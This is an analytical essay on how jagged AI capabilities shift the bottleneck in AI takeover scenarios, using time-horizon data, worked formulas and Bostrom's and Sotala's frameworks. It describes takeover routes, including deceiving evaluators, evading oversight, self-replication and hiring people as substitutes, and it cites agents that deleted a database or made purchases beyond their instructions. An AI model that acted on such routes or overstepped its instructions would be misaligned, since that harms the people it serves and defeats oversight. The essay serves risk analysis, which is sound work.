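# How uneven AI capabilities move the bottleneck in AI takeover scenarios

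## Uneven capabilities and what a takeover would require

In an AI takeover scenario, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. The scenario usually begins with a misaligned system, meaning one disposed to act against the intentions of the people who built it or use it. To take over, the system would also need to do several very different things, such as hiding its plans, breaking into computer networks, obtaining money and eventually keeping power stations and factories running. AI systems acquire these abilities at different rates, partly because some skills are easier to train than others. At any given time, the scenario is limited by the ability that falls furthest short of what it requires. This bottleneck can move as systems improve, so an account of it that is correct one year may be out of date two years later.

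### Jaggedness and its measurement

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. An AI system is far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the pattern does not follow what people find hard. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in which Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's language model GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it. On 18 tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. On another task, which the researchers chose because it was beyond the model's abilities, consultants with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. (MIT Sloan reports the drop as 19 percentage points, which is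 a different measure.) The consultants knew both kinds of task from their daily work but could not easily tell which ones the model could handle. The study was published in a journal in March 2026 but had circulated as a working paper since September 2023, when, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how AI affected professional work.

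The experiment measured people working with a model. Other writers have since applied the word to models on their own, which is the sense relevant to takeover scenarios.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a test of questions that most people find easy, provides a current example. Leading language models have contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Yet several models from different companies give the wrong number when shown a picture of coffee mugs and asked how many of those in front have no steam. On a single attempt, the five best of the 18 models tested answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly. When a model must succeed every time, over repeated attempts and closely related versions of a question, the average for the top five falls to 85.8%. Errors in visual perception account for 73%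 of the wrong answers.

Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant study, describes the present state a little differently. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a One Useful Thing essay on a new model from Anthropic, he finds the model still jagged enough to fall well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer mainly through simple errors. The two accounts are compatible, because someone who tries a model a few dozen times will seldom see a failure that occurs in 3% of attempts, but it will occur repeatedly in a plan with hundreds of steps. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes the same difficulty from the user's side. A model with high average quality can still be hard to use productively, because the user cannot tell where it will fail.

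To put a number on jaggedness, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start from human scores. All of them work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. For each task they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary:

z = (x − μ) / σ

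They then clip the result, so that nothing counts as more than, say, three standard deviations above or below the human average. Without the clipping, one task at which the model is vastly superhuman would swamp all the others. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores across the N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

where z̄ is their average. An index of 0 means that the model stands equally far above or below people at everything. It can therefore belong to a very weak model as well as to a very strong one.

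The worked example uses two benchmarks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, humans average 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, humans average 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's 41% is 1.02 standard deviations below average. The two values, 1.99 and −1.02, average 0.49 and each lies about 1.50 from that average, so the index is 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 14.25 and 75%, which are 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages and give an index of 0.91. The profile became smoother because the weaker skill gained 1.49 standard deviations while the stronger one gained 0.30.

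Morris and colleagues offer these figures to illustrate the method, without endorsing the two benchmarks, and leave measuring real models to later work. Choosing different tasks, or using experts instead of ordinary adults as the human baseline, would change the result. They also acknowledge that a single number loses the detail of the profile, and takeover scenarios depend on that detail. If Gemini 2.5 Pro's two scores were swapped, so that it excelled at visual puzzles and did badly at mathematics, the index would still be 1.50. The index therefore does not show which weakness matters. In late November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complained that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. This is a serious defect in an assistant, but it would be much less of a handicap to a system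 working against its users.

### What a takeover scenario needs

Which weaknesses matter depends on how severe the scenario is. An AI coding system once deleted a company's entire production database after a user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought goods for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, classes both cases as "deviation", harm that people can stop easily and at little cost. It reserves "bounded loss of control" for events that do great damage but that people can eventually contain, and "strict loss of control" for permanent and total catastrophe, such as human extinction. It sets the rough border between deviation and the other two categories at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, a figure adapted from a US government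 risk assessment. A lasting takeover would be a strict loss of control or close to it, even if people survived.

That scale sorts events by the damage they do. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* sorts them by what the system has to achieve, which is more useful for finding a bottleneck. A misaligned system can do harm inside the deployment its developer intended, for instance by slowly sabotaging computer security or safety research. It can also escape and run where the developer no longer controls it. Takeover is a further step, because the system would have to out-compete humanity for power over the world. Even if a reckless company made escape very easy, the escaped system would still face that problem. Evidence that a model has misbehaved or broken out of a test environment is therefore evidence about the earlier stages, and by itself is only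 weak evidence about takeover.

The Redwood essay gives rough guesses for how the risk grows, assuming the developer takes no special precautions against hidden misalignment. It considers the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research and development threefold equivalent to a 0.25% chance of takeover. The figure rises to about 5% for a tenfold speed-up and 25% for systems just able to do all such research without people. The essay calls these numbers very uncertain. If they are even roughly right, most of the danger arrives late, when systems can already replace a large share of human mental work.

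An analyst can find out what the last stage requires by splitting the scenario into components, the separate abilities or tasks without which it could not proceed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides a widely used starting list of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, contributed to this survey of the science.

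| Capability | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | Making and carrying out plans without supervision, using tools, delegating work and getting past obstacles |
| Deception | Systematically causing others to hold false beliefs, including beliefs about the system's own aims and actions |
| Theory of mind | Inferring what people believe and want, and predicting how they will reason |
| Situational awareness | Using information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is undergoing a test |
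| Oversight evasion | Getting around monitoring or switching it off |
| Persuasion | Bringing people to do or believe certain things |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Making or maintaining copies or variants of itself |

The steps in a takeover story roughly correspond to capabilities on the list. A model needs situational awareness and deception to behave well only while its developer is testing it. To then copy itself to outside computers and keep the copies running, it needs replication and enough agentic ability to cope when something goes wrong. It also needs persuasion if it depends on someone with a bank account or a key to a building.

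Bengio and colleagues stress that a system would have to combine several of these capabilities over long periods in the real world, and in February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not do this. They also name two conditions that capability tests don't cover. The system must have a propensity to use its abilities against human control, and people must have deployed it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. If either condition is not fully met, a takeover might not happen even if the system has every capability it needs.

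The table is explicitly a selection. It has no rows for network intrusion, AI research, mining, manufacturing or repair. Network intrusion is missing even though the accompanying text mentions offensive abilities as a way for a system to resist people who try to regain control. Some of these gaps reflect a choice of emphasis, since according to Stix and colleagues, the material around an earlier edition's definition of loss of control included offensive cyber ability and research and development.

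Such differences between lists are common across the field. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They found no clear consensus on which capabilities a system would need, or on what smaller abilities make up each capability. Researchers disagree, for example, on whether the dangers grouped under "autonomous replication" require a system to be able to copy itself at all. They also have not agreed on thresholds, the levels at which a capability becomes dangerous. For AI research, Anthropic set its first threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind asked whether AI had substantially accelerated AI development. Neither company framed its threshold in terms of loss of control. There is no accepted method for combining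 capabilities, so nobody can say whether moderate skill at both deception and hacking is worse than great skill at one of them.

Bengio and colleagues report the same disagreement about which combination of capabilities a takeover would require, and at what level. As a result, two people can accept every test result and still name different bottlenecks, because they have different scenarios in mind or different guesses about how much skill each scenario requires.

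### Routes, substitutes and time horizons

The output of a process is limited by its weakest step. Suppose a bakery can mix dough for 400 loaves an hour, bake 100 and deliver 250. It sells 100 loaves an hour, and a faster mixer wouldn't change that, because the oven is the bottleneck. If the owner buys more ovens, sales can rise to 250 an hour, at which point the delivery vans become the bottleneck.

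The owner could also rent a neighbour's oven as a substitute, which is anything that stands in for a missing ability. Or the bakery could stop baking and resell bread from a wholesaler, which requires money and vans but no oven. This is a different route, meaning a separate set of components that is enough to reach the same end. Takeover scenarios can also involve substitutes and different routes. Bengio and colleagues report that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that guard access to rented computing power, a key step in self-replication. The system could pay or deceive a person into opening the account, and that person would be a substitute. A route on which the system stayed on its developer's computers would not need this step.

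People can also act as substitutes without intending harm, by helping a system with the tasks it does badly. Morris and colleagues suggest that this dependence may make a very jagged system less dangerous than a smooth one. They expect jaggedness to last, but allow that a sufficiently advanced system might train away its own weaknesses.

The bakery owner can see whether dough, ovens or vans are furthest behind because all three have a capacity in loaves per hour, but deception and factory management have no such common unit. The closest thing to a general measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes. Its 80%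 horizon is shorter, because the stricter standard rules out some of the longer tasks.

Time horizons grow exponentially, so a shortfall, the gap between what a component requires and what systems can do, can be measured in doublings. If a component required eight-hour tasks and the best system managed one-hour tasks at the same success rate, the shortfall would be three doublings. Bengio and colleagues give an average doubling time of seven months since 2019. They also reported in February 2026 that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. A time horizon applies only to the kind of task used to measure it, so a half-hour horizon in programming doesn't show how well a system would persuade a suspicious official or repair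 a power line.

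## How the bottleneck passes from one component to another

A component that is far behind today may catch up quickly, leaving one that improves more slowly as the new bottleneck. Anyone who can estimate each component's shortfall and doubling time can calculate when the bottleneck would shift.

### Why abilities improve at different speeds

In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave four reasons why AI may stay uneven. The first is that some answers are easier to check than others. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earns a good score. This works very well in mathematics and programming, where a good score is easy to define, but badly for business strategy, where years may pass before anyone knows whether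 a plan was sound.

Some work also fits more easily into a prompt. A programmer can paste a whole code base into a model's context window, the text it can take in at one time. Toner contrasted this with the job of a colleague who manages the centre's finances and has to use several awkward university websites, know which guidance is out of date and know whom to ask for an exception.

Adversaries are another cause. A military user has an enemy with every reason to make the AI fail, while a scientist using it in her own laboratory does not. Toner thought that prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that a model will read, was already limiting the use of AI agents.

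The remaining cause is physical work. Machines can already mix and test some kinds of new material automatically. But Toner's husband, a chemist, builds parts for his equipment, works out why they don't quite fit, and builds others. Even the advice an older colleague could give him by video call draws on decades of handling such equipment.

The components of a takeover scenario differ in all four respects. An attempt to break into a computer is easy to check because it either works or fails, and most of the relevant material is text, but the attacker faces defenders. Running a power station is physical work, and it depends on much knowledge that the staff have never written down.

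METR, the research non-profit that developed the time horizon, has the broadest measurements of how fast AI improves in different domains. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks, using results up to about spring 2025. In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had 50% time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months.

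The Tesla figure is weak evidence about physical work in general. METR counted an hour of driving without the human taking over as success at an hour-long task, and relied on a website that collects drivers' reports. It thought Waymo, whose data it could not get, was probably far ahead of Tesla. METR could not establish a meaningful horizon for video questions, because questions about long videos were hardly more difficult than questions about short ones. It found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the sample had too few short-horizon domains to show whether abilities that lag usually catch up.

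These levels are now well out of date. In software, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current set of tasks. The spread between domains is the more useful result here. *Where is my ten minute AGI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows the same spread with extreme examples. The best systems at the time completed a little over 40% of a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. Other systems could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

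### When the bottleneck changes

In METR's comparison, the horizon for computer use was 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, computer use would need 21 to 27 months to reach software's 2025 level, consistent with METR's estimate that it was about two years behind.

The same calculation works for any component. Let g be its shortfall in doublings and d its doubling time in months. If the pace holds, the component reaches its requirement after g × d months, and after t months the remaining shortfall is g − t/d doublings.

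Now suppose that component B has the largest shortfall today and that component C has a smaller one but improves more slowly. The bottleneck passes from B to C when their remaining shortfalls are equal:

g_B − t/d_B = g_C − t/d_C

Solving for t gives

t = (g_B − g_C) / (1/d_B − 1/d_C)

The numerator is how much farther B has to go than C, and the denominator is how much faster B covers distance. The bottleneck passes from B to C before the route is complete only if C would finish later than B, which means g_C × d_C is larger than g_B × d_B.

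The following example uses invented numbers. A scenario has a single route with three components.

| Component | Shortfall today (doublings) | Doubling time | Shortfall after 15 months | Reaches its requirement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | 4 | 4 months | 0.25 | 16 months |
| Long-run planning | 6 | 4 months | 2.25 | 24 months |
| Physical operation | 3 | 20 months | 2.25 | 60 months |

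Planning is the bottleneck today, with a shortfall of six doublings. Physical operation becomes the bottleneck after (6 − 3) / (1/4 − 1/20) = 15 months, although it started with the smallest shortfall of the three. The route is complete after 60 months, when physical operation reaches its requirement.

Two analysts could therefore agree on every number in the table and still seem to contradict each other, because one calls planning the bottleneck since it holds the scenario back now, while the other names physical operation since it will arrive last. METR was using the second sense when it wrote that the date of full automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills that AI acquires.

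A modest error in estimating how fast one component improves can greatly change when the bottleneck moves. If planning doubles every seven months instead of every four, physical operation becomes the bottleneck after about 32 months instead of 15. The completion date stays at 60 months, because planning still finishes earlier, at 42. Errors about the slow component do change the completion date. One extra doubling in the requirement for physical operation delays the route by 20 months, while an extra doubling for planning causes no delay.

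### Substitutes and other routes

The example assumes that the system needs robots for its physical work. Suppose it could hire people instead, and that its ability to find, pay and direct them is two doublings short of what it needs and doubles every ten months (these figures are also invented). This alternative route still needs intrusion and planning. Hired labour is ready after 20 months, intrusion after 16 and planning after 24, so the route is complete at 24 months.

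At that point the robots are still 1.8 doublings short, but the scenario no longer requires them. Planning is the bottleneck throughout, so physical operation never delays the takeover.

A route is as slow as its slowest component, and a scenario is as fast as its fastest route. In symbols, the time to completion is

T = min over routes [ max over components (g × d) ]

Writers on catastrophic risk use the same logic for probabilities. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for the disaster to happen, and disjunctive if any one of several would be enough. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's analysis of power-seeking AI is conjunctive, with six conditions. Nate Soares, who argues that AI will probably lead to catastrophe, has used a disjunctive model. A conjunctive disaster can't be more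 likely than its least likely condition, and a disjunctive one is at least as likely as its most likely condition, but real scenarios mix the two.

People who want to prevent a takeover can also apply the rule in reverse. If banks and employers prevented an AI system from hiring anyone, completion in the example would move from 24 months back to 60. Slowing robot development would not delay completion while the system could still hire people.

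The requirements of a substitute are easy to underestimate. Hired people, for example, cost money, may talk to one another and may go to the police. The figure of two doublings represents all of these difficulties.

### Success rates and the weakest link

So far each component has been either ready or not. In reality a system has some chance of success at each step. Suppose that a plan has three steps, that all of them must succeed and that success at one does not affect the others. With chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the plan works with probability

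0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

With two strong steps at 0.9 and a weak step at 0.2, the product is 0.162. Perfecting both strong steps would raise it only to 0.2. Raising the weak step to 0.8 would give 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648, four times the original figure.

Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Michael Kremer proposed it in 1993 to help explain why rich countries make more complicated products than poor ones. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to work that machines take over task by task. It finds that the average exposure of a job's tasks to automation is a poor guide to the outcome, which depends on the structure of the bottlenecks. Automating one task also changes the gain from automating the others.

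The three-step plan has the same property. Improving the weak step from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 0.486 to the plan's chance of success when the other steps each succeed 90% of the time. If they each succeeded only half the time, the same improvement would add 0.15. Fixing the last weak component is therefore worth more once everything else works, both to an honest developer and to a misaligned system.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) multiplies the chances of success at each step to show how much people can add to an AI system. If work can pass freely between people and AI, each step goes to whoever does it better. Suppose people working alone have chances of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 of completing the three steps. They would complete the plan 20% of the time and the AI system alone would complete it 16% of the time, but together they would succeed 65% of the time. An AI system with one severe weakness can therefore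 be very effective if people do the work it does badly.

Coey points out that many jobs don't divide so neatly, and that passing on exactly the right tasks takes effort. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) describes a related effect in firms. It models production as a sequence of dependent steps, and finds that a firm may do best to give AI a step that people do better, if that step is part of a chain of AI steps. It also reports that, in practice, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. An AI system with something to hide would have another reason to keep such a step to itself, because any person it involved could expose it.

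### Retries and required reliability

A weak step matters much less if the system can try again. If each try succeeds with probability 0.2, ten independent tries all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.89. The three-step plan then has a 72% chance of success instead of 16%.

An intruder that can probe thousands of computers for flaws is roughly in this position. A model that tries to copy itself out of a closely watched data centre may not be, because if the first failure leads the developer to shut it down, its chance at that step stays at 0.2. Coey draws the same distinction between work where one success is enough, such as finding a proof that others can check, and work where one failure can do irreversible harm.

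Ten tries usually help less than the calculation suggests, because a system that has failed at a task tends to fail at it again. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. If attempts were independent, the model would have always succeeded or always failed in about 60% of model-task pairs. The actual share was 83%. METR reports that among tasks close to the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

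A 0.2 chance of success could therefore mean that the system has a one-in-five chance against any computer, or that it always gets into one computer in five and never into the other four. In the second case, ten attempts on the same computer still give a 0.2 chance of success, but one attempt on each of ten randomly chosen computers gives a 0.89 chance of getting into at least one. Retries help most when a system has many targets and needs to succeed against only one of them.

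When a system can't retry, it needs a high success rate on the first attempt, which enlarges the shortfall. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The two doubled at about the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore adds 2 to 2.6 doublings to the shortfall.

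For stricter standards, researchers have to extrapolate. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. A model with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work then has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for a success rate p, written T_p, follows from the 50% horizon:

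T_p / T_50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

By Ord's calculation, the tasks a model can complete with 80% reliability are 0.32 times as long as those it can complete with 50% reliability, which is not far from what the researchers had measured. For 99% reliability the ratio is about 1/70, so the task length has to double six more times to close the gap. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord estimated that a model would reach 99% reliability at a given task length about four years after it reached 50%.

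In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the ratio above is raised to the power 1/k. A value of k below 1 means that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, and Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most models. With k = 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks to roughly 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, a gap of ten doublings. METR's own curve fits slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as Hamilton's does. Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months for an ability whose horizon doubles every four months.

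It is also unclear whether the risk falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easier and harder tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve as tasks whose risk declines. Repeated attempts at the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. For five leading models in METR's older data, these repeats are evidence against a constant or falling risk, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer data, the answer depends on how METR obtained the human working times. Nobody can yet use these curves to predict how reliably a model would carry out a plan lasting months.

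### Requirements that rise

The invented example kept every requirement fixed. That is reasonable for repairing a power line, which is about as hard one year as the next, but less reasonable for network intrusion, because defenders are improving too. Of Toner's four causes of unevenness, only adversaries can raise a requirement as AI improves.

If defenders raise the requirement by one doubling every D months, the shortfall closes at a rate of 1/d − 1/D doublings a month. The system then catches up after

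g / (1/d − 1/D) months

In the example, intrusion had g = 4 and d = 4, and took 16 months against fixed defences. It takes 24 months if defences double every 12 months, 48 if they double every six months, and 80 if they double every five months. Intrusion would then finish after physical operation and become the last component on both routes. If defences double every four months or faster, the system never catches up.

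When attackers and defenders improve at nearly the same speed, the result is very sensitive to D. Changing D from six months to five adds 32 months. Toner argues on similar grounds for developing defensive uses of AI as fast as possible now. Defenders could wait for better models if progress were even, but with uneven progress, defence might be one of the abilities that lag.

The requirements for a takeover can also fall. If an electricity company lets AI agents control its equipment, the agents have less hacking to do, regardless of how good they are at it.

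### Why steady progress can cross a threshold suddenly

What a system can accomplish can change sharply even if its horizon grows at a constant rate. In METR's software data, each doubling of a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success at a given task by roughly 1.8. In a hypothetical plan of ten independent steps with no retries, a system might now succeed at each step half the time, with its horizon doubling every four months.

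| Months from now | Chance at one step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 77% | 7% |
| 16 | 92% | 42% |
| 24 | 97% | 76% |
| 32 | 99% | 92% |

The plan goes from nearly hopeless to an even chance of success in about 18 months. Eight months before the start of the table, its chance was below one in a million. Up to then, tests of the whole plan would have shown only failures, while tests of single steps would have shown steady improvement. Gans and Goldfarb find a similar jump in their model of firms, where a firm may automate several tasks at once even though machine quality improves smoothly.

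Ethan Mollick described such jumps in everyday work at the end of 2025. In *The Shape of AI*, published on One Useful Thing, he writes that a system is "only as functional as its worst components". His main example is slide presentations. Models had been able to read and summarise sources for over a year, but they had to build slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw an entire slide with legible text. This one improvement made the older skills useful for presentations almost at once.

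Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian who studied the growth of electrical systems and used it for the one problem that holds back a whole system. AI companies look for such problems and concentrate on them, as they did when their models' weakness in mathematics became an obvious obstacle.

This habit undermines the assumption of constant doubling times. Suppose that, in the robot route, developers notice after 15 months that physical operation has become the bottleneck, and they cut its doubling time from 20 months to 10. The remaining 2.25 doublings then take 22.5 months, so the whole route takes 37.5 months instead of 60. Some people expect a larger effect. As Toner describes their view, AI that automates AI research could fix whatever it is still bad at. She thinks they may be right but does not assume it.

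Some bottlenecks can't be sped up with more effort. Mollick cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 large reviews of medical evidence in two days, which would normally take about 12 working years. The model could not email researchers for unpublished data, so a person still had to handle those cases. He also expects clinical trials and regulators to hold up faster drug discovery, because they won't speed up with it. The slow component in a takeover scenario may also be a task done by people or institutions.

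Other abilities can keep improving while a late bottleneck remains. If the trends in the invented example continued for the full 60 months, planning would by then exceed its requirement by nine doublings, a factor of 512, and intrusion would exceed its own by 11. Coey argues more generally that once a very jagged system matches people at its worst task, it will be far better than people at most others. Waiting for the weakest ability to reach human level is therefore a poor precaution. A scenario that physical operation has delayed for years could move very quickly once that obstacle is gone.

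### What the model leaves out

The formulas treat each component as if it improved independently. But a new model is usually better than its predecessor at many things, so the shortfalls may shrink together. A forecaster who is wrong about one shortfall may also be wrong about the others in the same direction.

They also cover only the routes and components that somebody has thought of. Overlooking a route makes the estimated completion date too late, because an additional route can only bring it forward. Overlooking a component makes the estimate for its route too early. These errors may not cancel out. Toner observes that taking jaggedness seriously greatly increases the number of possible futures, because abilities could arrive in many different orders. The seven capabilities on the International AI Safety Report's list could arrive in 5,040 different orders.

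Task length is itself an uncertain measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian find that software tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model therefore moves from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how difficulty rises for tasks that take weeks or months.

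The largest gap is that nobody has measured how long a planning horizon, or how much physical work, a takeover would need. Suppose one analyst thinks a component requires month-long tasks and another thinks it requires year-long tasks. Their estimates differ by a factor of 12, or 3.6 doublings. That difference shifts the estimated date when AI meets the requirement by about 14 months if the ability doubles every four months, and by about six years if it doubles every 20 months.

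## 2014 to early 2025: from a single decisive ability to autonomous replication

No AI agent in 2014 could attempt the tasks in a takeover scenario, so writers had to reason about which abilities would matter most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave one of the best-known answers that year in his book *Superintelligence*. He described six "cognitive superpowers", one of which could help an AI system acquire the others.

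### An ability that produces the others

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, lists the six superpowers and their uses in a takeover.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Raising the system's own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, winning support and steering what people do |
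| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom's standard for a "superpower" is high, because he compares the system with the rest of civilisation combined. An AI that hacked better than any human expert would still lack the hacking superpower if the world's security staff, with all their tools, could match it.

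Bostrom expected AI systems to have very different skill profiles. He did not think a missing skill would necessarily hold a system back for long, because a system can use some narrow skills to develop others. A system that was excellent at AI research but had very poor social skills might use its research ability to improve them.

His takeover scenario relies on this. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly helpful in improving itself, until it makes most of the improvements itself. An intelligence explosion follows, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next, and it perhaps develops any superpowers it still lacks. The system then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly and, if necessary, escaping human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans to remove opposition.

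Intelligence amplification is effectively the only bottleneck in this scenario. Until the system can improve itself, nothing else matters much, and after that it gains the other abilities it lacks too quickly for their absence to cause a long delay.

That conclusion depends on how far the speed-up spreads. In the invented example of intrusion, planning and physical operation, the route took 60 months because physical operation improved so slowly. Suppose that after 20 months the system can automate AI research, and that every ability then improves ten times as fast. Planning needs one more doubling, which takes 0.4 months, and physical operation needs two, which take four months in total, so the route is complete after 24 months. If automating AI research only doubles the rate at which physical operation improves, the route takes 40 months. If it doesn't speed up physical operation at all,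 the route still takes 60 months.

Kaj Sotala, in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, similarly qualifies the idea of a speed explosion, in which AI systems design faster computers, run on them, and so design the next generation sooner. The pace is limited if they still need people to manufacture the computers, though Sotala adds that manufacturers may already have automated much of this work by the time such AI exists. He also writes that the limit would matter less at first if powerful computers were already plentiful when somebody found the right algorithm, because that person could run thousands or millions of AIs on existing machines.

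Other critics doubted that more intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom argued that slightly expanded mental faculties let humans dominate other animals, and that much greater intelligence should therefore bring extreme power. The computer scientist Ernest Davis replied, in a review quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, that a much larger growth in brain size before humans appeared had no such effect. He asked whether an advanced AI might be to people what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but does not control mice.

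Members of the reading group also questioned whether intelligence amplification was the only superpower that could start the process. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 8*, one of them pointed out that a system with extraordinary powers of manipulation could get human AI researchers to help it. A system with ordinary social skills and a lot of money, obtained by hacking or by being very productive, could probably do the same. If that is right, several of the six superpowers could start the process, and it would begin when the first of them arrived.

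Such conversions can fail, however. Another member worried about an AI that only traded shares and acquired a large part of the world's wealth. Someone replied that the world would permanently close the stock markets before letting one trader become that dominant. Money buys other abilities only while people will accept it, and they might stop accepting it from a system that had very visibly grown rich.

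### Crucial capabilities

Bostrom argues that an AI could become superintelligent and that superintelligence would enable it to take over the world. Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018) points out that a takeover requires much less than superintelligence. A superintelligent system is dangerous because, by assumption, it has every mental ability that a takeover requires. A system with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were worse than people at everything else.

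He called these abilities crucial capabilities. He had no complete list, and focused on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare because a system could use them to do major damage. His approach also answers a common objection to worries about superintelligence, that intelligence has many dimensions and no system will excel at all of them. A system only has to be good enough at the abilities it needs for its route to takeover.

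How capable an AI must be to be dangerous depends on the rest of the world. The skill in biological warfare it would need, for example, depends on how well the world can defend itself against biological attack. Some routes already require very little ability. A person of ordinary intelligence with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. An AI with the same authority would need little ability to do the same, so a government could supply most of what an AI lacks for this route by giving it control of the arsenal.

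Sotala also distinguished between two levels of success. Bostrom had used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Sotala added the *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. He counted a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people. An AI that released a deadly virus and was shut down a month later might have had a major strategic advantage without ever having a decisive one.

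A catastrophe and a lasting takeover can have different bottlenecks. A single crucial capability might be enough for an attack that kills millions. To keep control afterwards, a system must also deal with the survivors, defend its computers and replace the people who ran the power stations. A system may therefore be close to having the capabilities for a catastrophe while still far from having those for a lasting takeover.

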